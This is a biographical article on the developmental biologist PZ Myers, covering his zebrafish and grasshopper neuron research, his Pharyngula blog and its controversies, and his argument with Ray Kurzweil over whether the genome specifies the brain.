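# PZ Myers: developmental biologist, Morris professor and author of Pharyngula

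## Training, zebrafish research and teaching

Paul Zachary (PZ) Myers, born in 1957, is an American developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris and the writer of Pharyngula, a long-running blog about evolution, atheism and politics. His views on brains and AI drew attention because he had a large readership and had researched how nervous systems form. He attacked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts about reverse-engineering the brain and, later, proposals to copy a human mind into a computer.

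Developmental biology is the study of how a fertilised egg becomes an organism through cell division, movement, signalling and gene regulation. The whole course of an individual's development is called its ontogeny. Evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, is the study of how changes in development produce evolutionary change. Edge's contributor profile, *P Z Myers*, places his research in both fields, while the online magazine Cato Unbound describes him as a specialist in developmental biology and neurobiology. The magazine's description better fits his papers of the 1980s and 1990s, which are about embryonic nerve cells in fish and grasshoppers.

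The blog's name also comes from embryology. William Ballard coined "pharyngula" for the stage at which vertebrate embryos of different species look most alike. On the blog's *About* page, Myers writes that an embryo by then has the rudiments of most major organ systems, active Hox genes (which regulate the layout of the body), and a row of pharyngeal arches in the throat, whose tissue later contributes to jaws, ear bones or gills. He says he and his students spend a lot of their time on this period.

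### Career

According to his CV, Myers spent a year at DePauw University in Indiana, then earned a BS in zoology from the University of Washington in 1979. He did his graduate research with Charles Kimmel at the University of Oregon's Institute of Neuroscience and received his PhD in 1985. He then stayed for three years as manager and programmer of the institute's VAX, a type of minicomputer that many university departments shared at the time.

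In 1988 he returned to laboratory work as a postdoctoral researcher with Michael Bastiani at the University of Utah, where he became a research assistant professor in 1991. He was an assistant professor at Temple University in Philadelphia from 1993 to 2000. In 2000 he joined Morris, a small undergraduate campus in western Minnesota, at the same rank. He became an associate professor there in 2003, the last change of position listed on his CV.

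### Zebrafish motor neurons

Myers (2019) recalled in *spider update i peeked* that his adviser, Kimmel, had started as an immunologist, then mapped synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) in the salamander *Ambystoma*, and was just switching to zebrafish when Myers joined him.

The zebrafish is a small striped freshwater fish. The female sheds her eggs into the water and the embryos are transparent, so a researcher can follow single cells in a living embryo under a microscope without cutting it open. A more recent study of the same nerve cells, *Nexmifa Regulates Axon Morphogenesis in Motor Neurons in Zebrafish*, gives similar reasons for using the fish: its embryos are easy to image and manipulate. Some zebrafish neurons are also individually identifiable, so a researcher can find the same cell in the same place in different fish.

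Myers wanted to know how such cells become connected. A nerve cell sends its signals along a fibre called an axon. In the embryo, the axon has to grow from the cell body to a target that may be far away. The tip of the growing axon is called the growth cone. In *Growth Cone Dynamics during the Migration of an Identified Commissural Growth Cone*, Myers and Bastiani (1993) describe a typical growth cone as radiating many fine processes, called filopodia, which extend and retract quickly and can touch surfaces tens of micrometres away. In 1993 it was still unclear whether filopodia were sensors, like antennae, hooks that generate tension, or some of each.

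In *Pathway selection by growth cones of identified motoneurones*, Eisen, Myers and Westerfield (1986) watched identified motor neurons in live zebrafish embryos to test two accounts of how a motor neuron, a cell whose axon drives a muscle, comes to serve the right muscle. In one account, the axon grows only to the correct region from the start. In the other, it also grows to some wrong regions, and the embryo eliminates the mistakes later. The results supported the first account. Every axon they watched followed a stereotyped path from the beginning and reached only the region of muscle it would serve in the adult, and the territories of neighbouring motor neurons in a segment did not overlap.

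The numbers behind this work are in the doctoral thesis. Myers (1985), in *Morphology and development of spinal motoneurons of the zebrafish*, found only three "primary" motor neurons on each side of each body segment, and many details of their schedule:

- Primary motor neurons went through their final cell division 5 to 6 hours before the later, "secondary" ones, and began to grow axons about 5 hours earlier.
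- Their growth cones advanced at about 7 micrometres an hour overall, with sporadic pauses of up to 2 hours.
- While the axons grew out, the cell bodies themselves moved upwards through the spinal cord at 0.7 micrometres an hour.

Myers came up with the three cells' current names, CaP, MiP and RoP. They stand for caudal, middle and rostral primary, after the cells' positions from the tail end to the head end of the segment. He had first proposed, not very seriously, "Primary Zebrafish Motoneurons", which abbreviates to his initials, but a colleague, Walt Metcalfe, talked him out of it.

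A longer paper from the same year, *Development and axonal outgrowth of identified motoneurons in the zebrafish* (Myers, Eisen and Westerfield, 1986), related the growth of these cells to that of the Mauthner cell, a large neuron whose axon runs down the spinal cord. When the Mauthner cell fires, the muscles on one side of the body contract together and the fish bends sharply away from danger. The paper reported that the axons grew in a consistent order. CaP's axon left the spinal cord first, followed by the other primary axons. The Mauthner growth cone entered the spinal cord only after all the primary motor neurons of the trunk had started growing axons, and the secondary motor neurons put out growth cones only after it had gone past.

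The paper suggests that this order may help determine which cells the Mauthner axon contacts. It favours interactions with the surroundings over timing as the explanation for the route out to the muscle. Both suggestions rested on observations of normal embryos, which can show that one event regularly precedes another but not that the second depends on the first. Four years later, Pike and Eisen (1990) tested one possible dependence in *Identified primary motoneurons in embryonic zebrafish select appropriate pathways*, and showed that a primary motor neuron's axon takes the right path even when the other primary motor neurons are absent.

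### A year of electron microscopy

The idea that the Mauthner cell connects directly to CaP led to what Myers calls a miserable year. His thesis committee asked how he knew that the two cells formed a synapse, and whether he had looked. A light microscope could not show this, so he needed electron microscopy, which uses electrons to image very thin slices of tissue in enough detail to show the connections between nerve cells. Myers had never done it. He tells the story in *Why wasn’t this machine in my life 35 years ago?*, a post on Freethought Blogs, the network that hosts his blog, and he describes the same procedures again in his later arguments about scanning brains.

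The work began with fixation, which means treating tissue with chemicals, or freezing it rapidly, to preserve its structure. Myers used a mixture of aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place by linking them together. If the mixture was not exactly right, the tissue came out full of holes. He then treated the embryo with osmium tetroxide, which binds to cell membranes and makes them show up under the microscope. He remembers warnings that its fumes can also fix the user's corneas.

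Once the embryo was embedded in epoxy, he cut it into extremely thin slices on an ultramicrotome, using glass knives he had to make himself. A knife could chatter across the block and spoil the section, and a small nick in the blade gouged a furrow through every slice. Sometimes the fixation was perfect but the cutting ruined the sample. He scooped the surviving slices onto fine copper grids for the microscope. Luck mattered here too, since the most interesting part of a slice could land on an opaque grid wire, or the slice he needed could be the one he had lost.

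After about a year of this, Myers gave up without getting a picture of the synapse and turned to work that would let him graduate. This is his own recollection, told decades later and partly for laughs, but the difficulties he lists are specific.

*Whole-Brain Serial-Section Electron Microscopy in Larval Zebrafish* prompted the post. Its team had automated the cutting. A diamond knife sliced a fish five and a half days old, and a moving tape caught each section as it came off the blade. The team mounted about 68 metres of tape on 80 silicon wafers, with roughly 227 sections on each, or some 18,000 in all. Its detailed atlas of the brain alone took up 4.9 terabytes, about a million times the capacity of the first hard drive Myers owned. The team also traced the CaP axon through around 2,200 sections. Myers reckoned he had probably cut half that number in his whole year. Researchers had by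 then demonstrated the Mauthner-to-CaP synapse with several other techniques, and he assumed it was somewhere in the new data too.

Automation handled the slicing and collecting, but the fish still had to be fixed first, which killed them. Myers later used this point to argue against brain uploading.

### The grasshopper growth cone

At Utah, Myers went back to watching living cells, this time in grasshopper embryos. He and Bastiani chose a neuron called Q1, found on each side of every ganglion (a cluster of nerve cells). The axons of the two Q1 neurons are the first to cross the body's midline along a particular route. They meet in the middle, then each grows along the other to the opposite side.

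The two researchers coated single Q1 cells with a fluorescent dye and recorded them with an intensified video camera, usually taking one measurement every three minutes. Because the light that makes the dye glow also harms the cell, custom software called axovideo, running on a Macintosh II, opened a shutter only for each exposure. Labelled cells could then grow for 12 to 24 hours before they showed obvious damage. The method slowed the growth cones, which averaged 4.2 micrometres an hour against an estimated 8 in undisturbed embryos, but they still took the normal route.

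In 8 of 15 recordings, the growth cone stopped or abruptly pulled back at the midline, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. In the other 7, it crossed without halting. Myers and Bastiani had labelled both Q1 cells in three of those seven cases, and saw the advance speed up at the moment filopodia from the two sides touched.

This led them to kill Q1 and its sister cell Q2 on one side of 41 ganglia, before the surviving Q1 had started towards the midline. A day later, the survivor had stopped at the midline in 51% of cases, strayed onto abnormal paths in 10% and grown across normally in 39%. The partner cell clearly matters, since none of the undisturbed neurons they filmed went astray. But the paper's abstract says that removing the opposite Q1 "blocks" the advance, which is too strong given that 39% crossed normally without it. Because Q2 died too, the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing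 one cell from that of losing both.

When Q1 turned towards the midline, 82% of its filopodia pointed that way, because the growth cone was producing more of them on that side. These filopodia extended and retracted no faster or slower than the rest. They lasted only slightly longer, and that difference disappeared when the researchers corrected for short filopodia they could not see. This was unexpected under a simple theory of guidance, in which filopodia stick better to some surfaces than to others, so that those pointing the right way last longer and pull the growth cone after them. Myers and Bastiani concluded that any adhesive signal must be weak, so that the cell has to combine many small contacts, or that the cue is not adhesive at all.

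For the companion paper, *Cell-Cell Interactions during the Migration of an Identified Commissural Growth Cone* (1993), Myers and Bastiani injected dye into 249 cells to find out which neighbours were joined by gap junctions, small channels that let molecules pass directly from cell to cell. These connections changed over time. Dye from Q1 usually reached a pair of nearby "corner cells" first. But when the growth cone of another neuron, MP1, arrived at Q1's cell body, dye reached MP1 first in 83% of injections, and in 28% when Q1's own growth cone passed over MP1's cell body. It remained unknown whether these brief connections steer the axon.

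The companion paper also contains electron micrographs of labelled Q1 axons, from embryos fixed for 12 to 24 hours in two of the aldehydes that Myers had struggled with in Oregon.

### From fish to spiders

Myers kept zebrafish for most of his time at Morris before switching to spiders. By October 2018, according to Freethought Blogs' *spider update no photos* (2018), he was breeding spiders and had ordered reagents for work on their embryos, though he planned no experiments until he had a stable colony. In his sabbatical report, posted in Freethought Blogs' *Work, work, work, work* (2019), he identified the species as the common American house spider, *Parasteatoda tepidariorum*. It is an emerging laboratory species in developmental biology and is easy to get; he caught most of his stock in his garage. He let the last zebrafish die of natural causes and shut down the tanks.

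He said he switched from zebrafish to spiders because he wanted an animal he could study in its natural habitat, among other species. The switch also changed how he thought about evidence. In Freethought Blogs' *Another day, another overwhelming mess of spiders* (2019), written at a research meeting, he admitted that years with zebrafish had led him to assume that biology could be understood by studying one convenient animal in ever greater depth. The people around him now checked every observation against a dozen closely related species and a dozen distant ones. This comparative approach is much closer to evo-devo than his papers on growth cones were. The early observations in his report are modest, mainly that the spiders vary considerably in fine details such as their pigment spots.

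### Teaching and retirement

By August 2026 Myers had, by his own count, been teaching for more than 40 years (Pharyngula, *Behold, my replacement!*, 2026), which must include some of his time at Oregon. He returned to the classroom in 2026 after a sabbatical in autumn 2025. At the end of the spring term, he set aside a three-hour laboratory session to read students' draft reports and suggest changes the day before they were due (Pharyngula, *Last gasp of Spring 2026*, 2026).

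Myers's autumn course was cell biology. He wrote in Pharyngula's *This is one of those weeks* (2026) that it opened with chemistry because new students typically have not yet realised how much of it biology involves. When one of them told him in September that the class had more maths than any of their others, he took this as a sign that he was teaching it well.

It was also his last time teaching cell biology. On 10 August he wrote in Pharyngula's *It's that time* (2026) that he would be retired by the same point in 2027. In November he sat with the other biologists at Morris while they planned classes for 2027–2028, when he will no longer be teaching there. On 4 December he wrote in Pharyngula's *I'm not dead yet, but close to it* (2026) that he was finishing the course for "the very last time".

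## Pharyngula and online atheism

Myers was arguing with creationists online long before he had a blog. He dates the start to 1993 in *About PZ Myers* on Freethought Blogs. Much of this kind of argument then took place on Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web. Many early science bloggers got their start in those disputes and kept the combative style, according to Scientific American's *Science Blogs*, a history of science blogging.

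Myers started Pharyngula.org in June 2002 as a class writing exercise in which students had to submit short essays for publication online. When the project ended, he still had the software and began using it himself. In a 2011 interview on MPR News' *Bright Ideas*, he gave a simpler account, saying that it was summer in Morris, he had a computer in front of him, and he started typing. He also gave the year as 2003, but this looks like a slip, since Alexa, a company that measured web traffic, dated the site to 19 June 2002.

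The early posts were about life in a small town, children and the local turtles. Myers told MPR that he then "discovered a talent for ranting", mostly about creationism, and his readership began to grow. He credited graduate school with teaching him to look for what was wrong with every paper, a habit he later applied to religion.

Myers also helped found The Panda's Thumb, a group blog about evolution, and started Tangled Bank, one of the first blog "carnivals". Bloggers submitted their best recent posts, and a different blog hosted each edition's list of links. Tangled Bank helped science bloggers find one another when they had few other ways to do so.

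### The move to ScienceBlogs

Pharyngula then moved to ScienceBlogs, a network owned by Seed Media Group, the publisher of the science magazine *Seed*. Columbia Journalism Review recounts the network's history from tweets by Christopher Mims, who helped create it. An intern listed science blogs in a spreadsheet with their estimated traffic, and Seed invited the top 20, plus a few of the intern's favourites. Mims was already interested in Myers. The bloggers could write whatever they liked because, Mims said, nobody would have joined otherwise.

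Accounts differ on whether Pharyngula moved in 2005 or 2006. The physicist Chad Orzel, whose blog was another of the original 14, gives the most precise dates. In *Ten Years Before the Blog*, Orzel (2012) recalls signing his contract in December 2005, after seeing a test page that used Pharyngula as an example. Seed was therefore preparing for the move in 2005, but the site opened to the public on 11 January 2006.

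Orzel's pay depended on page views, so he started posting several times a day. If Myers had similar terms, they suited how he worked. He told MPR that he began each morning with a few hundred e-mails from people urging him to write about something. He picked a few that made him angry and wrote about them quickly, and then his readers got angry too. He called it "a great deal of fun."

### National Geographic and Freethought Blogs

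ScienceBlogs had more than 100 blogs in April 2009. In July 2010, Seed let Pepsi create a nutrition blog on the network. Seed cancelled it after bloggers began leaving in protest, but about a quarter of the network's bloggers left anyway. By April 2011 the network was down to 60 blogs.

That month, National Geographic took over the running of ScienceBlogs. Retraction Watch's *More details emerge on ScienceBlogs National Geographic deal* (2011) drew on a recording of a conference call in which Seed's finance chief told the bloggers that Seed would keep ownership, while National Geographic would run the site, its editorial content and its advertising. Myers was therefore not quite right when he told his readers that "basically, we've been bought".

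On the same call, David Braun of National Geographic said that the organisation's standards applied to all its content and that it avoided "unjustifiable offense". Ed Brayton, who ran a regular item called "Dumbass Quote of the Day", asked what this would mean for him. Braun would not comment on individual cases.

Myers and Brayton responded by starting a network with three other bloggers: The Digital Cuttlefish, Chris Rodda and DarkSyde. *Freethought Blog Network Startup* (The Panda's Thumb, 2011) announced that Freethought Blogs would open on 1 August. Myers called the arrangement an "acceptable compromise" with National Geographic, which had no connection to the new site. He would publish all of Pharyngula there and copy to ScienceBlogs only the posts he considered compatible with its more conservative approach, mostly those about science.

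Yong (2011) reported in *I’ve got your missing links right here (9 July 2011)* that Myers declared ScienceBlogs "dead" when *Scientific American* launched a rival network of 47 blogs. ScienceBlogs lasted another six years. On its final day, Myers wrote in Freethought Blogs' *The end of Scienceblogs. Long live Scienceblogs!* (2017) that the new managers had not understood what they were taking on. He said that a botched software upgrade had cost him about a third of his comments, and that the managers neglected the site after that.

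Myers was hardly neutral, but others had similar complaints. Orzel wrote that the upgrade had apparently wiped the archives of everyone who had left. Knight Science Journalism's *National Geographic announces its Phenomena blog network (with an all-star cast)* said that the organisation "never showed any real enthusiasm" for ScienceBlogs.

### Readership and recognition

In July 2006, the journal *Nature* ranked Pharyngula first among blogs written by scientists, using data from Technorati, a blog search engine that ranked sites by how many other blogs linked to them. MPR News' *Popular science in the blogosphere* called Pharyngula the most read science blog and the 179th most read of more than 46 million blogs on any subject. MPR's figures appear to come from Technorati too, in which case they measure links from other blogs rather than readership.

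By June 2011 the blog was getting about three million visits a month, according to MPR, though one regular reader could account for dozens of them. Myers thought his readers were mostly liberal, varied widely in age, and were "unfortunately, mostly white", which he considered a weakness of the atheist movement in general. In a 2010 post on the blog, he attacked Ray Kurzweil's ideas about the brain.

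Myers received recognition mainly from humanist organisations. The American Humanist Association named him Humanist of the Year in 2009, and the International Humanist and Ethical Union gave him its International Humanist Award in 2011. The asteroid 153298 Paulmyers was named after him in 2008. He could also draw a crowd. In August 2009, 304 people visited the Creation Museum in Kentucky on a trip linked to a student conference where he was the keynote speaker.

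Random House published Myers's book *The Happy Atheist* in August 2013. It consists largely of earlier blog posts, though the blogger Greg Laden, an admirer, found the essays more refined than the originals.

### The Pivar lawsuit

In July 2007, Myers reviewed *Lifecode*, a book by the art collector Stuart Pivar. Pivar argued that self-organisation in the embryo and fetus determines an organism's development and final structure. Myers replied that the book's diagrams and ideas came from Pivar's imagination and had no basis in evidence. As a developmental biologist, Myers was well placed to judge whether the drawings resembled real embryos.

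After some argument in the blog's comments, Pivar sued Myers for libel in August but withdrew the suit within a week, before any court ruled on the review. He said that "the real issue got sidelined" and that his quarrel was more with Seed Media Group.

### Expelled from *Expelled*

The film producer Mark Mathis interviewed Myers in 2007 for what Mathis described as a documentary about science and religion called *Crossroads*. It became *Expelled: No Intelligence Allowed*, in which the presenter Ben Stein accuses universities of driving out scientists who support intelligent design, the hypothesis that nature contains evidence of a supernatural designer. *Expel, expelling, expelled!* (Slack, 2008) reports that Myers agreed to take part before he knew what the film would argue. Myers called this way of interviewing people "fundamentally dishonest".

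On 20 March 2008, Myers went to a film preview at the Mall of America, near Minneapolis, with his family and the biologist Richard Dawkins, author of *The God Delusion*. While they waited, a guard told Myers that the producer wanted him to leave. Dawkins, who also appears in the film, got in.

The two sides disagreed about whether Myers had any right to be there. The Washington Examiner's *Expelled from 'Expelled'* (2008) claimed that he had tried to "sneak into" an invitation-only screening and that Mathis feared he would disrupt it. But Minnesota Atheists' *PZ Myers, Biology Professor from UMN Morris Removed From 'Expelled'* (2008) said that the tickets were free and that he had registered in advance under his own name, which makes "sneak" hard to defend.

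After being turned away from the film, Myers walked to the mall's Apple Store and posted the story from there. In an interview quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Pioneer Press* (2008), he said the blog had its highest traffic so far the next day. Dawkins called the publicity "a gift" to opponents of creationism, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted in The Panda's Thumb's *NY Times* (2008). Mathis focused instead on the question session after the film, where he said he had watched Dawkins "shrink", a claim Dawkins disputed.

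### The communion wafer

The protest that followed in July had much more serious consequences. Catholics believe that the wafer a priest consecrates at Mass becomes the body of Christ. On 29 June 2008, a student at the University of Central Florida took one away from a campus Mass instead of eating it. He returned it a week later, after reporting threats. Bill Donohue, president of the Catholic League, an American advocacy group, said expulsion should be among the possible punishments.

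In a post on 8 July, Myers mocked the reaction as a fuss over a "cracker". He asked readers to send him consecrated wafers and promised to treat them with "profound disrespect" and photograph them. Two days later, the League complained to the university that its website linked to the blog and that Myers had breached its code of conduct on civility, according to the Catholic League's *Chronology of a Desecration*. The university removed the link, which it said broke its web policy. Catholic News Agency's *Professor who threatened to desecrate Eucharist has not been disciplined, university says* also quotes a message in which the Morris chancellor, Jacqueline Johnson, regretted the upset and hoped that staff would be civil outside work too.

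Donohue then accused Myers of showing more respect to Islam, pointing out that in 2006 Myers had criticised the publication of cartoons of Muhammad. Myers answered that he would treat both religions equally. On 24 July, he pushed a rusty nail through a wafer and some pages from an English translation of the Koran and from *The God Delusion*. He threw them in the rubbish with coffee grounds and a banana peel, and posted a photograph. "Nothing must be held sacred," he wrote. "Question everything."

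Myers presented this as a matter of civil liberties, saying that Donohue wanted non-believers to revere the wafer as Catholics do. This works as an answer to Donohue, but not to the Church. Myers conceded to a Catholic radio host that no Church official had told him to believe in the wafer. He offered to return the wafers if the Church disavowed Donohue's tactics and the people who had threatened him. He went ahead a week later, which also offended Catholics who had nothing to do with Donohue.

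The League demanded sanctions and then his dismissal, arguing that Christian students could not expect fair treatment from him. Its chronology, however, includes no incident in his classroom. In a statement on 25 July, Johnson called discrimination or harassment over religion "reprehensible" and said that the code prohibited it in the workplace. She also affirmed that faculty could speak as public citizens without "institutional discipline or restraint". Donohue took her mention of the code to mean that Myers had broken it. On 31 July she wrote to him that the posts were on a personal blog and so did not break the code.

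Inside Higher Ed reported that by then Myers had received about 12,000 e-mails, almost all apparently prompted by the League, which had published his address. Some threatened him. He was pleased that the university had not punished him, though he said he had taken his freedom of speech for granted. He found the removal of the link "a little bit bothersome".

Some of the criticism came from other nonbelievers. In *Sacrilege!*, Daniel (2008) sided with Myers overall but doubted that anyone involved would remember the episode as their best moment. Joe Foley, a board member of the Secular Student Alliance, said that Myers had gone too far and that atheists should have more than "ridicule and pranks" to offer believers willing to talk politely.

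Chris Mooney and Sheril Kirshenbaum went further in their 2009 book *Unscientific America*. They had blogged on ScienceBlogs, and in a passage quoted in *Atheist Slap Fight* (2009) they named Myers as one of the central reasons they left. In Discover's *Some More Words to the New Atheist Blogosphere on Unscientific America*, they argued that blogs like Pharyngula made it harder to interest Americans in science by attacking their religion. In Butterflies and Wheels' *Unscientific America and the ‘New’ Atheists*, Myers declined to discuss their criticisms of him personally and said they did not understand the atheist position.

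Mooney and Kirshenbaum disagreed with Myers partly because their goals differed. They wanted more of the public to listen to scientists, while Myers told MPR in 2011 that he wanted to wear away the "unwarranted respect" that religion receives. He said he was happy to tolerate believers, but that this did not mean being polite about their ideas. He had taken a similar position in Freethought Blogs' *Stop using the lens of your preconceptions* (2010), where he rejected advice that science blogs should explain more and give fewer opinions, and wrote that Pharyngula did not appeal to everyone and did not need to.

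### Breaks with the movement

The blog's commenters could be as harsh as Myers. He told MPR that creationists used to come regularly to argue, but that by 2011 few would still jump into "the piranha tank", which he admitted had become a bit of a problem. Chris Clarke, an environmental writer who joined as co-author in September 2012, left the following August, partly because he found the commenters unpleasant.

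In April 2015, Atheist Ireland publicly dissociated itself from Myers and apologised for having given him platforms to speak. Its statement condemned his "hurtful and dehumanising, hateful and violent, unjust and defamatory rhetoric". It said that he was unjust to individuals and increased prejudice against atheists. The second charge resembled one Mooney and Kirshenbaum had made about science, but it came from an organisation that campaigned for atheism.

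Michael Nugent, the group's chairperson, also criticised Myers on his own site. In *PZ Myers and the Little Shop of Hatred*, Nugent reports that Myers later closed the social side of his blog and complained about his own commenters. He quotes Myers as saying he would follow his own whims and no longer try to create "a hospitable atmosphere". In Nugent's view, Myers had learned nothing useful, since he had always encouraged his readers to attack outsiders the way they were now attacking an insider.

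Myers rejected the label "New Atheist" in July 2017. Journalists and critics had used "New Atheism" since the mid-2000s for the outspoken criticism of religion associated with Dawkins and others. Myers wrote that the label had stuck despite his and others' protests, and that New Atheism was "the same old atheism with a fancy artisan label". He now wanted to be called simply an atheist.

Myers had raised this objection before. In 2011 he told MPR that there was nothing in New Atheism that Bertrand Russell had not already said, and that none of its leading figures liked the name. But he still called Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett his "buddies" and spoke of the movement as "we". By 2017 he no longer wanted to be counted as part of it.

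His network had shrunk in the meantime. According to Atheism Wiki's *Freethought Blogs*, the network's traffic fell significantly during 2015, and many of its prominent bloggers left for a new site, The Orbit. In March 2016, Alexa ranked the network 11,666th among websites in the United States. Amazon, which owned Alexa, closed the service in 2022, so there is no current Alexa ranking.

As of December 2026, Myers still writes Pharyngula on Freethought Blogs, more than 24 years after he started it for a class. He runs it independently of the university, so it can continue after he retires from Morris in 2027.

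## The argument from embryonic development against Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil spent decades working on speech recognition and other kinds of pattern recognition, but he is best known for his forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes the Singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He argues that the pace of change grows exponentially, multiplying in each period instead of rising by a fixed amount. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his two main dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity.

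Kurzweil expected some of this progress to come from reverse-engineering the brain, by which he meant learning how it works well enough to build machines that use the same principles. Myers, who had trained on the developing nervous systems of zebrafish, thought Kurzweil badly misunderstood how brains form.

### The cow lineage

Myers first criticized "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's book. Each point is an event in the history of life or technology. One axis shows how long ago the event happened and the other shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

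*Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes an objection Myers made in a 2009 post. He wrote that one could find "similar taxonomic divisions in the cow lineage", so cows had kept pace with primates for the first few billion years of the chart. He asked whether cows had been "on course to the Singularity" and whether they still were.

Cows and humans share the same ancestors for most of that time. The origin of life, complex cells, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period and the first mammals are all part of the history of cattle as well as ours. Kurzweil then follows the primates, the apes and the genus *Homo*, but he could equally have followed the hoofed mammals, the ruminants and the genus *Bos*. The gaps shrink partly because people tracing a family tree tend to mark finer divisions near the end that interests them.

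Kurzweil had tried to rule out this kind of bias by combining 15 lists of key events, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists produced much the same line. But combining them evens out only each author's quirks, not any preference they all share, and every author was looking back from the human present. A merged version by the physicist Theodore Modis still includes the first orangutan and the split between chimpanzees and humans.

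Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) also pointed out that the chart stops about 30 years before the book came out, and that extending the line to 2005 implied a revolutionary invention roughly every week. Neither objection affects Kurzweil's separate figures on the falling cost of computing.

### A million lines of code

The larger dispute began in August 2010, when Kurzweil spoke at a conference called the Singularity Summit. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported for *Wired* that he had used the size of the human genome to argue that the brain was not too complicated to reverse-engineer. The calculation went as follows:

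- The genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which needs two bits, so the total is 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
- Removing repetition and compressing the rest without losing anything leaves about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that is for the brain, which makes 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

The last step allows 25 bytes per line. Terry Sejnowski, head of the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

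Kurzweil had been making versions of this estimate for years, drawing the same conclusion from different figures. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that a genome of only 12 million bytes specified the brain. In a talk published as Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, the figure was 23 million, and Kurzweil (2007) gave 50 to 100 million.

### The genome as data

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers attacked one sentence in the article: "The design of the brain is in the genome." He called this "utterly false". In his account, the genome contains molecular tools and regulatory DNA that acts like conditional logic, making cells respond to their surroundings. The brain then develops through interactions between cells, "of which we understand only a tiny fraction".

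Myers also put his argument in computing terms: "The genome is not the program; it's the data." The program is ontogeny, during which cells use the data to build an organism. To get a brain from the sequence, one would therefore have to simulate the embryo, working out how each protein folds, which other proteins it affects, and what is happening in every cell and its neighbours.

Myers picked two brain proteins from a database to show how hard this would be. One of them, RHEB, is a chain of only 184 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and Myers said Kurzweil would reduce it to "about 12 bytes". RHEB helps control how cells grow and multiply. It activates MTORC1, a cluster of proteins that starts the production of other proteins, but inhibits MTORC2, a related cluster that acts on a protein called AKT. Nobody can explain what RHEB does without explaining these partners too. Biologists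 discovered these interactions by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others.

His other example, FABP7, has 132 amino acids, or "8 bytes". Cells called radial glia make it in the developing nervous system. Notch, a system neighbouring cells use to signal to one another, controls its production. Mice lacking two of the Notch receptors made significantly less of the protein in the forebrain. So a cell's use of the gene depends on signals from the cells around it.

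Myers does not explain his byte counts. They are consistent with counting one byte per amino acid and dividing by 16, the ratio of Kurzweil's 800 million bytes to his 50 million. This gives 11.5 for RHEB and 8.25 for FABP7. But DNA specifies each amino acid with three bases of two bits each, so the instructions for RHEB take up 1,104 bits, or 138 bytes. Dividing that by 16 gives about 9.

The division itself is a bigger problem than this small slip. Sixteen was Kurzweil's average compression factor for the whole genome, where he expected to save space by removing repeated sequences, and a single gene has far less repetition. He was also estimating how much space the sequence takes up, and never claimed that 12 bytes could explain what RHEB does.

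### Kurzweil's answer and the processor analogy

Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and had meant only that people would understand the brain's "basic principles of operation" by then. The date seems to have been a reporting error. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), another version of the same article, gives 2030, as does the headline in *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a forum thread from 18 August. In 2002 Kurzweil predicted a detailed model of the brain within 25 years. He later told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had always said 2029.

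He also said that the genome was "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He had mentioned it to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In his view, the genome limited only the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He added that the brain repeats many of its parts. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times.

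Myers could have seen some of this in the article he was attacking. Ganapati quotes Kurzweil as saying the aim was "not necessarily to build a grand simulation", and reports his view that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until it had knowledge and training. But the mistake was easy to make, because the article opens with brain simulation and the genome calculation comes straight after the million lines of code.

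Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that he did not care about the date. He objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning it, and that "exponential" meant little without those measures. A penny in the bank grows exponentially too, he wrote, but it would not make him a millionaire in 20 years. In fact, even a penny that doubled every year would be worth only about $10,500 by then.

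Myers argued that a small "seed of information" such as the genome can start a process that gains information as it goes along, so the size of the seed does not limit how much information the result contains. He compared judging the result by the size of the genome to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word must be simpler than everyone thought. A perfect copy of the processor would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

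Myers accepted that the cortex has a repetitive structure, but he pointed out that each of its pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell there, is "as unique as a snowflake". He argued that these differences matter, and that a billion identical modules would not make a working brain.

### How short could the description be?

Critics in online discussions said Myers had misunderstood information theory, and they were right on this narrow point. The relevant idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low.

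Write K for this length, B for the design of a newborn's brain, G for the genome, and M for everything else that has to act on the genome to produce a brain. Then:

K(B) ≤ K(G) + K(M) + c

Here c is the small, fixed extra length needed to join the two descriptions. The inequality holds because a program containing G and M could run all of development and output the result. Interactions between cells can make the result look far more complicated than the genome, but they do not lengthen the result's shortest description. New information has to come from outside the genome or from chance.

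The two men also used "environment" to mean different things. Myers often meant a cell's surroundings inside the embryo, while Kurzweil meant the world a person learns from. In Myers's grasshopper embryos, a nerve cell often failed to cross the midline after losing its partner on the other side. That partner was part of the growing cell's environment, but both cells developed from the same genome, so a description of the whole embryo needs no extra information for the partner.

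The processor analogy fails because programmers write *Halo* and load it from outside. The closest equivalent in a brain is what a person learns, which Kurzweil had excluded from his estimate. In the earlier talk published by Edge, he had said that a brain holds millions of times more information than the genome. He had also said that the genome sets limits on wiring that is otherwise partly random, and that learning then organises it. This account of development is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with Myers's claim that Kurzweil "knows nothing about how the brain works".

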